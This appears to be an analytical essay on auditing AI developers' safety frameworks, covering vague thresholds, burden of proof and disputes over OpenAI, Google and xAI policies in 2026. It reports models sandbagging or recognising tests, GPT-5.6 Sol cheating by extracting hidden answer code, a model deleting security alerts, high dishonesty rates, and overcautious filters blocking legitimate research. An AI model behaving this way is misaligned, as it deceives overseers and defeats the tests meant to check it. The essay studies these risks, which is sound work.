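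An auditor can't repeat a safety test if the system card gives only the final score. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5 per cent of attempts. A team that makes 10 attempts has a 60 per cent chance of seeing no successes (0.95 to the power of 10), while a team that makes 100 has less than a 1 per cent chance. The first team could honestly report that the model can't do the task, and the second that it can. To find out why the reports differ, an auditor needs the exact model, the instructions it received, the tools it could use and the number of attempts.

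A model may change before an auditor examines it, because developers retrain models, attach new tools to them and release variants. In October 2026 alone, OpenAI's safety page listed an update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and an addendum to Astra's system card for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Such documents help, but the auditor still has to decide whether old results apply to the new version. Between its regular risk reports, Anthropic must publish a new analysis of a newly released model only if it determines that the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Several small improvements could each fall below that threshold.

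Internal use is even harder to check because no customers or outside researchers can notice problems. If a model reaches the High level in biology, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, although the company must protect the model from theft earlier. For cyberattack, the framework also requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving once internal use becomes "large-scale". In November 2026, OpenAI said it monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and the resulting logs could be valuable to an auditor. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. An auditor could also check that figure against the company's records, but it wouldn't prove that the monitoring catches what matters.

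Redactions leave the public with even less information. Anthropic may remove material from a risk report for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, among others. It now promises to disclose that each redaction exists, which its April policy did not require. But readers still can't tell whether the missing material is instructions for a weapon or an embarrassing test result. Someone who has read both versions can, and Anthropic lets its outside reviewers state publicly whether the missing material affects their disagreements with the company. Employees are another check, though a weaker one than before. In April, Anthropic promised the unredacted report to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now guarantees that version to at least 200 employees and gives the rest of the staff with ordinary clearance a version with minimal redactions.

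### When a model recognises the test

All these problems would become easier if companies gave auditors more access, but access might not help when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Tests often look artificial: the task is unusually tidy, the company in it doesn't exist, and failure seems to have no consequences. A model that notices such clues may behave differently than it would in real use. OpenAI uses the term "sandbagging" for cases where a model's ability and tendency to do this undermine a test, for instance by hiding a dangerous skill.

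Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 per cent of real tasks but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will then misbehave in only 0.4 per cent of tests, and an auditor who runs 200 tests will have a 45 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Running 20,000 tests would give her a precise estimate of 0.4 per cent, which is still a tenth of the real rate. She could not tell from these results whether the model also misbehaved in only 0.4 per cent of real tasks.

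If a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, OpenAI's 2025 framework proposes either finding a way of testing that overcomes this or assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model could do if it tried. Both are reasonable once someone suspects sandbagging, but a model that hides it well enough gives no cause for suspicion. Testers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but OpenAI points out that a model is harder to monitor when it leaves its intention to cheat out of that reasoning.

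Collman and colleagues report that researchers who found worrying behaviour in models sometimes also found signs that the models were trying to conceal it. They argue that testers may have only a narrow window, or none, in which to detect a dangerous ability. The reported cases show that concealment can happen but not how often, so the argument is a better reason to distrust a clean result than to assume the worst. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't make guarantees about technology that may increasingly "detect and manipulate testing". It also warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind its risk assessments, in which case the models could tamper with the evidence about themselves. An auditor should therefore ask what the developer did to check whether the model recognised it was being tested, such as comparing its behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour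 in tests disguised as ordinary work.

### Rewriting a vague clause

Suppose Calder's policy contains this promise:

> Before deploying a significantly more capable model, Calder will rigorously test it for dangerous biological capabilities and promptly apply appropriate safeguards.

It sounds responsible, but an auditor couldn't answer basic questions about it:

- More capable than which model, and by what measure?
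- Does "deploying" include use by Calder's own engineers?
- Which test must Calder run, and would one afternoon be rigorous?
- What result calls for safeguards, and which ones are appropriate?
- Does "promptly" mean before the launch or a month after it?
- If staff retrain the model after the test, must they repeat it?
- What document would show that any of this happened?

A version she could audit might read:

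> Before anyone outside the evaluation team uses a new or retrained model, the team will run the Calder Novice Trial, version 2. The team will first spend at least 400 staff hours finding ways to get the model's best performance. At least 100 novices will then plan a set laboratory procedure, half using the model with its refusals removed and half using a search engine. Examiners will mark each plan out of 100. If the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's average advantage extends to 15 marks or more, Calder will apply every safeguard in Annex B before wider use begins. Within ten working days of the trial, the team will file the results and a signed decision. Calder will keep these, the tested model, its instructions and all transcripts for five years.

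The confidence interval is the range of true advantages that fits the trial's result reasonably well. If individual marks have a standard deviation of 20, a trial with 100 novices gives a range of about 8 marks either side of the result. Calder could then avoid the safeguards only if the measured advantage were below about 7 marks. With 40 novices, the range would be about 13 marks either side, and the measured advantage would have to be below about 2. A small, inconclusive trial now makes the safeguards harder to avoid, so Calder has a reason to run a larger one.

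An auditor could check nearly all of this from files and interviews, but not whether 15 marks is the right limit or whether the safeguards in Annex B are strong enough. Those are questions for an adequacy review, and the reviewer would at least have specific provisions to criticise.

### The case for loose wording

Karnofsky (2024) makes a serious argument against writing policies this way too early. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* contrasts AI with older industries. Nuclear regulators can put probabilities on a limited set of accidents that would damage a reactor core, and drug regulators can test for effects that they define in advance. The dangers from AI are much broader, and the most worrying systems didn't exist yet in 2024, so nobody could study them. Karnofsky thought that reaching a mature understanding might take decades, so he wanted companies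 to publish rough commitments, try them out and improve them, as they do with their products. He suggested that critics might do better to look at how often companies revise their policies, and whether they list their open questions and eventually resolve them, than to attack early policies for lack of rigour.

This was a good defence of a first draft, but it gets weaker as evidence accumulates. OpenAI has since rated two models Critical for cyberattack, so companies no longer have to reason entirely about hypothetical systems, at least in that field. The record of revision is mixed. Notes to Anthropic's current threshold for novel weapons make it more precise by explaining that a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and by comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But Anthropic has dropped specific lists of safeguards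 for future models because it found them "overly rigid". It now focuses on the argument a developer should make, which is harder to audit.

Dean Ball argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. His argument is about legislation, and it supports loose laws better than loose company policies. A legislature may need years to correct a bad number, whereas Anthropic has twice replaced its policy after 27 days. A law that prescribes little also depends more on companies' own policies, so if those are vague too, a regulator has little to enforce.

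Exact rules also have drawbacks, because they become outdated and people can game them. A few years ago, a company could sensibly decide when to test a model by how much computing power went into training it. But OpenAI explained in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so a capable model might now fall below the threshold and go untested. Calder, for example, could train its model to do badly on the one procedure in the Novice Trial, or recruit novices who are very good with search engines, and still comply with the exact wording of the clause.

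Developers could leave the meaning of "meaningful help" to judgement but specify who decides, by what date and on which version of the model, and require written reasons. An auditor still couldn't prove that a particular judgement was wrong, but she could compare it with earlier ones. At Calder, she would have found two identical sets of scores, filed a few months apart, with opposite decisions.

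## How a test result becomes a decision that a threshold was crossed

An auditor who found those two sets of scores would want to know how the same evidence led to opposite decisions. The change from "meaningful" to "substantial" partly explains it, but Calder's staff had made several choices before anyone argued about either word. They had decided what to measure, which tests to use, how hard to try to get the model's best performance, how to mark its answers and what to compare the results with. Then they had to decide what to do about an unclear result and whether to trust the scores. Each choice has several defensible options, and a developer that wants to sell its model can usually tell which ones would help it do so.

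### From a sentence to a score

Testing directly whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon would be too dangerous, so Calder measures a stand-in. Written questions are the easiest to run. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that leading models already beat experts on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that cover biological knowledge and planning laboratory work. But a high score doesn't show that a novice would know what to ask or could carry out the answer in a laboratory. A trial in which novices do harmless laboratory work is a closer stand-in, but it takes months.

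A lenient developer can exploit the gap between the questions and the trial. When its model does well on the questions, it can object that they are unrealistic and sell the model while it waits for the trial. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether the objection is an excuse, because the questions really are unrealistic.

Calder also has to choose how many tests to run and how to combine their results. Suppose it runs five, and a dangerous model has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the warning mark on each, independently of the others. If one warning is enough for a declaration, Calder will catch the model almost every time. If the committee requires warnings on all five, it will catch the model only 33 per cent of the time (0.8 to the power of 5).

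Fixing the tests in advance would limit this freedom, but Anthropic stopped doing so in October 2024. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that predefined tests may miss new risks, and that the company's best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. These are fair reasons, but staff can now decide which results matter after seeing them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) asks what number would have triggered the biology threshold for Anthropic's newest model, which is released as Fable for general use and as Mythos, with looser safeguards, for vetted customers. The researchers who ran the biology trial could have answered that kind of question, because they registered their analysis plan before they knew which participants had used a model.

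The developer also decides how much effort to put into elicitation. Anthropic's first policy set a figure of 1 per cent of computing power for this work. In 2024 Anthropic replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from attackers, because specific methods go out of date. The developer therefore decides how determined it assumes attackers will be. The amount of effort can change a result completely. A model that solves a task in 20 per cent of single attempts will solve it at least once in 89 per cent of sets of ten, and an attacker who can recognise a good answer needs only one success.

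Collman and colleagues complain that several companies' policies treat the measured score as the model's real ability, when it is only a lower bound. They are right that this underestimates ability, though some tests are affected more than others. If testers have spent months on a model and outside users later find nothing new, the score is probably close to the model's real ability.

### Three answers from one set of runs

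METR (2026) got estimates that differed more than twentyfold from a single set of runs, depending on how it marked the answers. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long people need. The test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

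Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests that would mark its work. METR then had to decide how to count these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
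|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

If a safety policy set its threshold at 50 hours, Sol would fall below it under the first method and above it under the other two. METR normally uses the first method, which rated Sol roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February, and weaker than Claude Mythos, as Transformer points out.

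None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success overrates a model that cheated because it couldn't do the work. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it learns most from. The best choice also depends on the danger being assessed. A faked result shouldn't count as evidence that a model can automate research, but finding and exploiting a flaw in software is very close to the skill that a cyberattack threshold describes.

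METR follows a standing rule and published all three figures, so readers can see how much the result depends on the rule. A developer that chose its method after seeing the results and published only one figure could report 11 hours without saying anything false. It could also influence the figure before testing through the wording of the instructions, which METR believes affects how often a model cheats.

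### Compared with what?

A developer can also reduce the measured uplift by giving the comparison group better tools. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline limits this, as does Google DeepMind's baseline of a world without generative AI.

The two companies' thresholds measure different things, though. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about how much a model helps novices. Google DeepMind's first weapons threshold, in the wording METR collected in December 2025, is about whether a model's help to attackers with low to medium resources would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

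A laboratory trial bears fairly directly on OpenAI's threshold, because it measures assistance. Expected harm also depends on how many people try and how much damage a success would do. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt an attack that would kill a million people, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year, and a model that triples their chances adds another 4,000. If only one group tries every five years, the same model adds 40. No test of the model can show how many groups will try, so under Google DeepMind's wording a lenient developer could accept a high uplift figure and still argue that the threshold has not been crossed because there are few attackers. An advantage of that wording is that it covers the harm people actually fear, and a small uplift would count as serious if there were many attackers.

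Meta's framework, as METR quotes it, sets thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. This wording seems to allow Meta to argue that its model hasn't crossed a threshold because an attacker could get the same help from a rival's model. If every developer argued this way, the whole industry could reach a dangerous level of capability without any company declaring that it had crossed a threshold.

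Small choices also add up. Suppose Calder 3 really multiplies a novice's chance of success by 3, and the threshold is 2. Light elicitation reduces the measured uplift by a fifth, to 2.4. Strict marking takes off another fifth, giving 1.9, and a generous comparison group takes off another fifth, giving 1.5. Someone could defend each of these choices, and any one alone would have left the model above the threshold.

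### When the result could go either way

Many tests end without a clear answer, and the decision then depends on where the burden of proof lies. Either safeguards apply unless someone rules out the danger, or they apply only once someone shows that the danger exists.

The biology trial published in February 2026 is a good example because its researchers took more care than most. They registered the design in advance, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without mid-2025 AI models, and had independent judges assess the work. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most were very small or very short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the trial as the largest public one of its kind.

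The trial estimated that novices with a model were about 1.4 times as successful as those without one. The interval around this uplift estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made novices somewhat less successful, or more than two and a half times as successful.

OpenAI doesn't translate "meaningful" into a number, so I use 2 as an illustrative threshold. The estimate is below 2 but the interval extends above it, so the trial neither shows the danger nor rules it out. If the interval is a 95 per cent range and the uncertainty is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13 per cent chance that the true uplift is more than 2. In the first version of the decision model, Calder declared that the threshold was crossed when the probability was above 20 per cent, while society wanted a declaration above 1 per cent. With a result like this one, a developer and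 the public would disagree about whether to declare even if they read the trial in the same way.

The number itself matters just as much. With a threshold of 3, the same data would rule the danger out.

If the estimate stayed at 1.4, a trial with about three times as many novices would bring the top of the interval below 2. But whether a developer wants a larger trial depends on who has the burden of proof. The next table gives the chance of misjudging whether a model crosses the threshold of 2, for a fairly harmless model (true uplift 1.2) and a dangerous one (true uplift 3). It covers trials as precise as the February one and trials with four times as many people.

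| Mistake | Safeguards apply unless the whole interval is below 2 | Safeguards apply only if the whole interval is above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded safeguards on the harmless model, 153 novices | 65% | Under 0.1% |
| No safeguards on the dangerous model, 153 novices | Under 0.1% | 76% |
| Unneeded safeguards on the harmless model, 612 novices | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| No safeguards on the dangerous model, 612 novices | Under 0.1% | 29% |

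With 153 novices, a rule that requires safeguards only after a trial proves danger misses the dangerous model three times out of four. A more cautious rule, which requires safeguards unless the trial rules out danger, almost never misses it but imposes safeguards on the harmless model about two times out of three. More participants make both rules more accurate. The cautious rule gives the developer a reason to pay for them, because a precise trial can show that a harmless model doesn't need safeguards. Under the first rule, the developer benefits from a small, imprecise trial because it is less likely to prove that a model is dangerous.

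Developers differ on where they place the burden of proof. Amazon's framework, as quoted by METR, applies safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold, so danger must be shown. Anthropic, by contrast, began in October 2024 to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Collman and colleagues, who are harsh about most of these policies, praised that requirement. Anthropic's current policy is less demanding on this point because it treats the threshold for automating AI research as met if the company determines that it is. If the company can't decide, the threshold is treated as uncrossed.

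In its *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It held the second judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous version. If the rule had required Anthropic to rule out the danger, enough uncertainty would by itself have required it to declare the threshold crossed. The practical difference may have been small here, because for the higher threshold Anthropic mainly plans to extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use.

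The February trial can't settle such cases, because it tested models from mid-2025 and developers have since released much more capable ones. Good trials with people take months, and by the time the results are in, the model is old. Many decisions will therefore depend on who has the burden of proof, even if every developer pays for excellent trials.

### Overruling the numbers

Experts may set a test result aside and still judge whether a threshold was crossed, as METR did with Sol. It didn't regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement, so it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Together these suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. METR concluded that the model wouldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

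That was a sensible judgement, and METR explained it openly. But an argument from the trend works only while models improve gradually. It would fail for a model much more capable than its predecessors, which is when a threshold matters most.

Combining several weak pieces of evidence also takes judgement. The table of contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) outlines an argument about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. One claim is that severe misalignment of a pervasive and unknown kind is "very unlikely". It is supported by four weaker claims, based on evidence such as experience with earlier models and the alignment tests, that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

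Four modest reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If the odds start out even, four independent findings that each cut them to a third would leave a probability of about 1 per cent. But if all four depended on the same assumption, they might be worth little more than one finding, and the probability would be nearer 25 per cent. One obvious assumption they might share is that the model didn't know it was being tested. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. To check the words "very unlikely", readers therefore need to know how far the four claims overlap.

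Experts can overrule a test result in either direction. Calder's committee was cautious in January, when it declared the threshold crossed although its trial was inconclusive. A lenient committee would regularly explain away alarming results but accept reassuring ones as they stand. An auditor could look for this pattern by counting, over several years, how often the committee departed from a test result and in which direction.

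### When AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research leaves more to judgement than the biology thresholds do. Besides the doubling of progress, it covers any model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that the doubling referred to progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. The February text could also be read as referring to research speed, and people often describe it that way. The difference is large, because twice as much research work may produce much less than twice as much progress.

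Anthropic makes the measurement itself, and the policy doesn't name an index to use. Any index leaves choices open, such as the period over which to measure the pace of progress. Suppose Calder's models scored 100, 106 and 112 at six-month intervals without much help from AI, a pace of 12 points a year. With AI help, the next two score 120 and 132. The pace is then 20 points a year over the last full year, or 1.7 times the old one, but 24 points a year over the last six months, exactly double. A committee that uses the full-year figure will find that the threshold hasn't been crossed, and it can reasonably say that six months is too short to establish a trend.

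The company must also work out the cause, since progress can speed up because it hired more people or bought more computers. The clause favors caution here by requiring only that a doubling be "plausibly" due to automation. The last condition is stricter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) required only that a continuing trend "could" bring still greater acceleration, but since July this has had to seem likely.

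The July wording also added a comparison with the company's fastest past rate, which covers the case where AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose the company's models used to improve 9-fold a year, measured in computing power and better algorithms. Progress then gets harder, so the rate would fall to 3-fold without AI but stays at 9-fold with it. Since 9 is 3 times 3, the company makes in one year the progress that would take two years without AI. This could count as a doubling under the April wording but not under the July wording, because 9-fold is no faster than the old record.

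Anthropic argues that a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect an explosion, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. It admits that this idea has been hard to turn into a working test. The argument is reasonable about speed, but in this example AI would be doing work worth half of all progress, so supervising it would raise many of the same problems even though no threshold had been crossed.

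The company's conclusions during 2026 were:

| Date | Document | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Policy update on Claude Opus 4.6 | Had not crossed the earlier version of the threshold, though ruling it out was "increasingly difficult" |
| July | System card for Claude Opus 5 | Not close to replacing researchers, and below the threshold for acceleration |
| 1 September | System card for Mythos 5.1 | Well below human researchers; acceleration "in line with current trends" |
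| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | Had not met the threshold, though the assessment was "uncertain" |
| 10 November | Amended stock market prospectus | Anthropic had met the threshold, judging by future models and the overall rate of progress |

The September wording is hard to interpret because the threshold compares progress with a world in which AI contributes little, while a current trend may already include a large contribution from AI. A model could be in line with the trend even if the trend was approaching double the old rate. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the August risk report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and that METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the report's figures.

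Zinner points out that the two November documents can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. This is useful because a faster pace shows up in benchmarks only after the research has happened. In a version of the prospectus filed on 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

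A forecast lets a company act early, but it is harder for others to check. As Zinner notes, Anthropic didn't name the models in the filing or give a size or date for the speed-up, and it has kept some of its forecasts private. Anthropic used its discretion here to declare a threshold met, even though commercial pressure would push the other way. A company that wanted to avoid a declaration could just as easily forecast a slowdown, and outsiders would have as little evidence to check it against.

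### The price of caution

A developer can limit its own discretion with a safety margin, which means acting some distance before the danger point. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed its tests would still need about six times as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) to become dangerous.

The buffer is a sound idea, but nobody knew how to measure it. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer and that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It then dropped the figure. A margin stated in test scores, like the one in Calder's rewritten promise, is easier to apply, but somebody still has to choose how wide to make it.

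Newer models make that choice harder. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. That difficulty is a good reason for a wider margin, but it doesn't show how much wider the margin should be.

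The alternative is a precautionary declaration, in which the developer treats a threshold as crossed without deciding whether it has been. Anthropic did something similar for research automation in February. Ruling out that threshold required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like", so Anthropic didn't rely on them alone. It also wrote a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold. When the safeguard applies either way, staff gain nothing by arguing that a model falls short of the threshold.

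This worked partly because a report imposes little burden, while other safeguards burden users considerably. Fable's filters block most biology research tasks and pass the request to another model, so many legitimate scientists don't get the best model. In September, Anthropic said it had chosen a wider safety margin for cybersecurity, so its filters would continue to block some harmless requests. In early testing, version 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than 5.1, and Help Net Security reports the company's claim that the safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, more than half of the earlier blocks added no protection.

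Delay can set a developer back even more. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and would move more than 100 additional employees to safety work. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei considers six weeks substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model help develop its successors, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026). A fixed period is less open to dispute than a threshold because anyone with access to the records can count the days, but it applies equally to dangerous and harmless models.

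Precaution can also leave the original question unanswered. In January, Calder treated the threshold as crossed, so it didn't need the larger trial that would have finished in May. By the autumn it still didn't know how much its model helped a novice. When the committee met to consider Calder 4, it had the same ambiguous scores, remembered less clearly why it had been cautious, and had no evidence that would have made the opposite decision hard to defend.

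## Disputed readings of the rules, 2025 to 2026

Calder is invented, but outsiders have accused three real developers of interpreting their own rules too generously. Most of the accusations come from the Midas Project, which isn't a neutral judge either, because it campaigns for stricter rules. For OpenAI and xAI, though, readers can check the accusations almost entirely from the companies' own documents.

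### OpenAI and long-range autonomy

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code. It was the first model the company treated as High for cyberattack. Under OpenAI's framework, that rating calls for protection against theft and customer misuse. It also calls for safeguards against misalignment once internal use becomes large-scale.

The dispute is about whether this last requirement is conditional. OpenAI set out its thresholds in a table with one column for risks and another for safeguards. The risk column describes a model that gets round the company's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction). The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy.

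OpenAI decided that the condition applied to the safeguards too. In a note near the end of its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it said it had recently realised that its wording was "ambiguous", that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities, and that it would make this clearer in future versions. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, so it didn't think the requirement applied. It didn't claim to have met the requirement either. Its internal monitoring checked the model's work only after the fact, and OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report that its framework describes.

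The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore California's frontier AI law, which since January has required large developers to follow the policies they publish. The group also argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said its proxy tests had shown no long-range autonomy, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

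The best argument for OpenAI's reading is that the framework's purpose is to match safeguards to risks, and if this risk requires autonomy, a model without autonomy doesn't pose it. A second table, which covers capabilities that OpenAI is still researching, gives this reading some support because its call for a misalignment report appears in the row on long-range autonomy.

The wording of the safeguards column counts against OpenAI's reading. OpenAI wrote other conditions into that column, such as "for external deployment", so it could have added one about autonomy. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims the company can make to argue that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. OpenAI could therefore have made its argument in a safeguards report, with evidence for the Safety Advisory Group to assess. Under OpenAI's reading, a model without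 autonomy never needs such a report, so that claim would have little use at the High level.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis written before anyone knew which model the table would affect, concluded that a High cyber rating "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. That timing makes it better evidence of how the words read than anything either side wrote during the dispute. It favours the Midas Project, although the "probably" gives OpenAI some support for calling the text unclear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told his followers in February that the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

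Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its conclusion depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for that. The evidence in its system card is mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, the model found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that recorded security alerts, and deleted the alerts it had set off. The exercise called for evading defences, so the model wasn't disobeying, but a misaligned model would need much the same skill to hide from its developer. But the model solved none of the challenges that Irregular, an outside security firm, set to test whether it could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks.

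OpenAI also used different burdens of proof for the two abilities. It treated the model as High for cyberattack because it couldn't rule out that level of ability, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it. If it had applied the first standard to both, the lack of a good test for autonomy would have been a reason to require the safeguards.

In February, California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such questions before a release. Later events made the disputed requirement look more important. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the Hugging Face breach as one reason the company had come to see monitoring, alignment and containment as more urgent. The breach shows that OpenAI needed to worry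 about what its models might do before release as well as what customers might do with them, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous.

### Google and the Deep Think update

Google's case is harder to judge because the public account comes almost entirely from Gallagher, whose organisation made the complaint. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult reasoning. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of symbolic reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In the passage Gallagher quotes from its framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

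The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found no reason to hold the update back. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro seven days later and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for a week while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

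The inference is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The two scores also exaggerate the update's effect because they compare the new Deep Think with ordinary Gemini 3 Pro, not the previous Deep Think. Some of the difference may come from the mode itself.

It would still be hard to argue that a score more than two and a half times as high was not a material increase in performance. Google's first answer doesn't address this, because the promise depends on what the update can do, not on whether the underlying model is new. A mode that gets much more out of an old model could also make it more dangerous. Google could reply that skill at abstract puzzles is weak evidence of skill with weapons or cyberattacks, but the quoted passage makes no exception for gains of that kind, and only new tests would show whether the skill carried over to those areas.

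Google's second answer might be a complete defence, because in the quoted words Google promised only to run evaluations, not to publish the results. If it ran suitable tests before the launch, it may have kept that promise. But Google didn't tell the Midas Project which tests it ran or when, and outsiders still don't know which model was behind the update. Google could settle the question by publishing a model version, a date and a list of tests, none of which would help an attacker.

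### xAI and the 50 per cent limit

xAI's rule left much less to interpretation, since it was a number. The company, which makes the Grok models, measures honesty with a benchmark of 1,000 questions called MASK. A tester first puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then asks about the same subject neutrally to find out what it believes, and compares the two answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, the criterion for deploying a system is a rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

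This is a generous limit, and the way xAI calculates the rate makes it more generous. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs on 80 per cent of the questions and lies on 60 per cent of those. Its dishonesty rate is 48 per cent, so it passes, even though it lies on most of the questions where it has a consistent belief.

Six days later, xAI published its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent for the new coding model. The test had 1,000 questions, so chance can't explain a result so far above 50 per cent. xAI suggested that the rate might be partly due to its safety training, which taught the model to answer every query that didn't show a clear intent to do something prohibited.

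Gallagher describes xAI's defence as a claim that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. xAI's model card makes a weaker claim and doesn't mention the limit. In it, xAI wrote that it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". Earlier in the card, xAI said it ran most of the same tests as on Grok 4 because people could use the model for general chat. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also notes that xAI didn't directly acknowledge a violation.

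xAI had a better defence available in the framework's final section, which allows that the expected benefits of a particular "type of release" may outweigh the risks that one benchmark identifies. xAI's example is a model with dangerous cyber skills that goes only to trusted defenders. The company could have argued that a coding tool was another such case, but it would have had to explain what the benefits were and why they outweighed the risk. Because the clause is so broad, almost any release could satisfy the framework, so the numerical limit was less firm than it looked.

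Gallagher argues that dishonesty may matter more in a coding model, because such models act on their own and the danger at issue is loss of control. This worry is reasonable, since a coding agent that lies about whether its tests passed could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed. But MASK measures lying under pressure in conversation, which may not predict how honestly a model reports on its own work. xAI could have tested that directly, but its model card doesn't include such a test.

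xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) introduces the company's next release, an efficient version of Grok 4 that can skip its reasoning step to answer faster. Microsoft offers the model through Azure, and its page there, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, lists two dishonesty rates, one of them above the limit. xAI's earlier explanation doesn't cover this release, because Grok 4 Fast isn't a coding model.

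Gallagher mistakenly calls the later figure for Grok 4.1 an "honesty rate of 49%". In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), 49 per cent is the rate of dishonesty.

| Model | MASK dishonesty rate | Below 50 per cent? |
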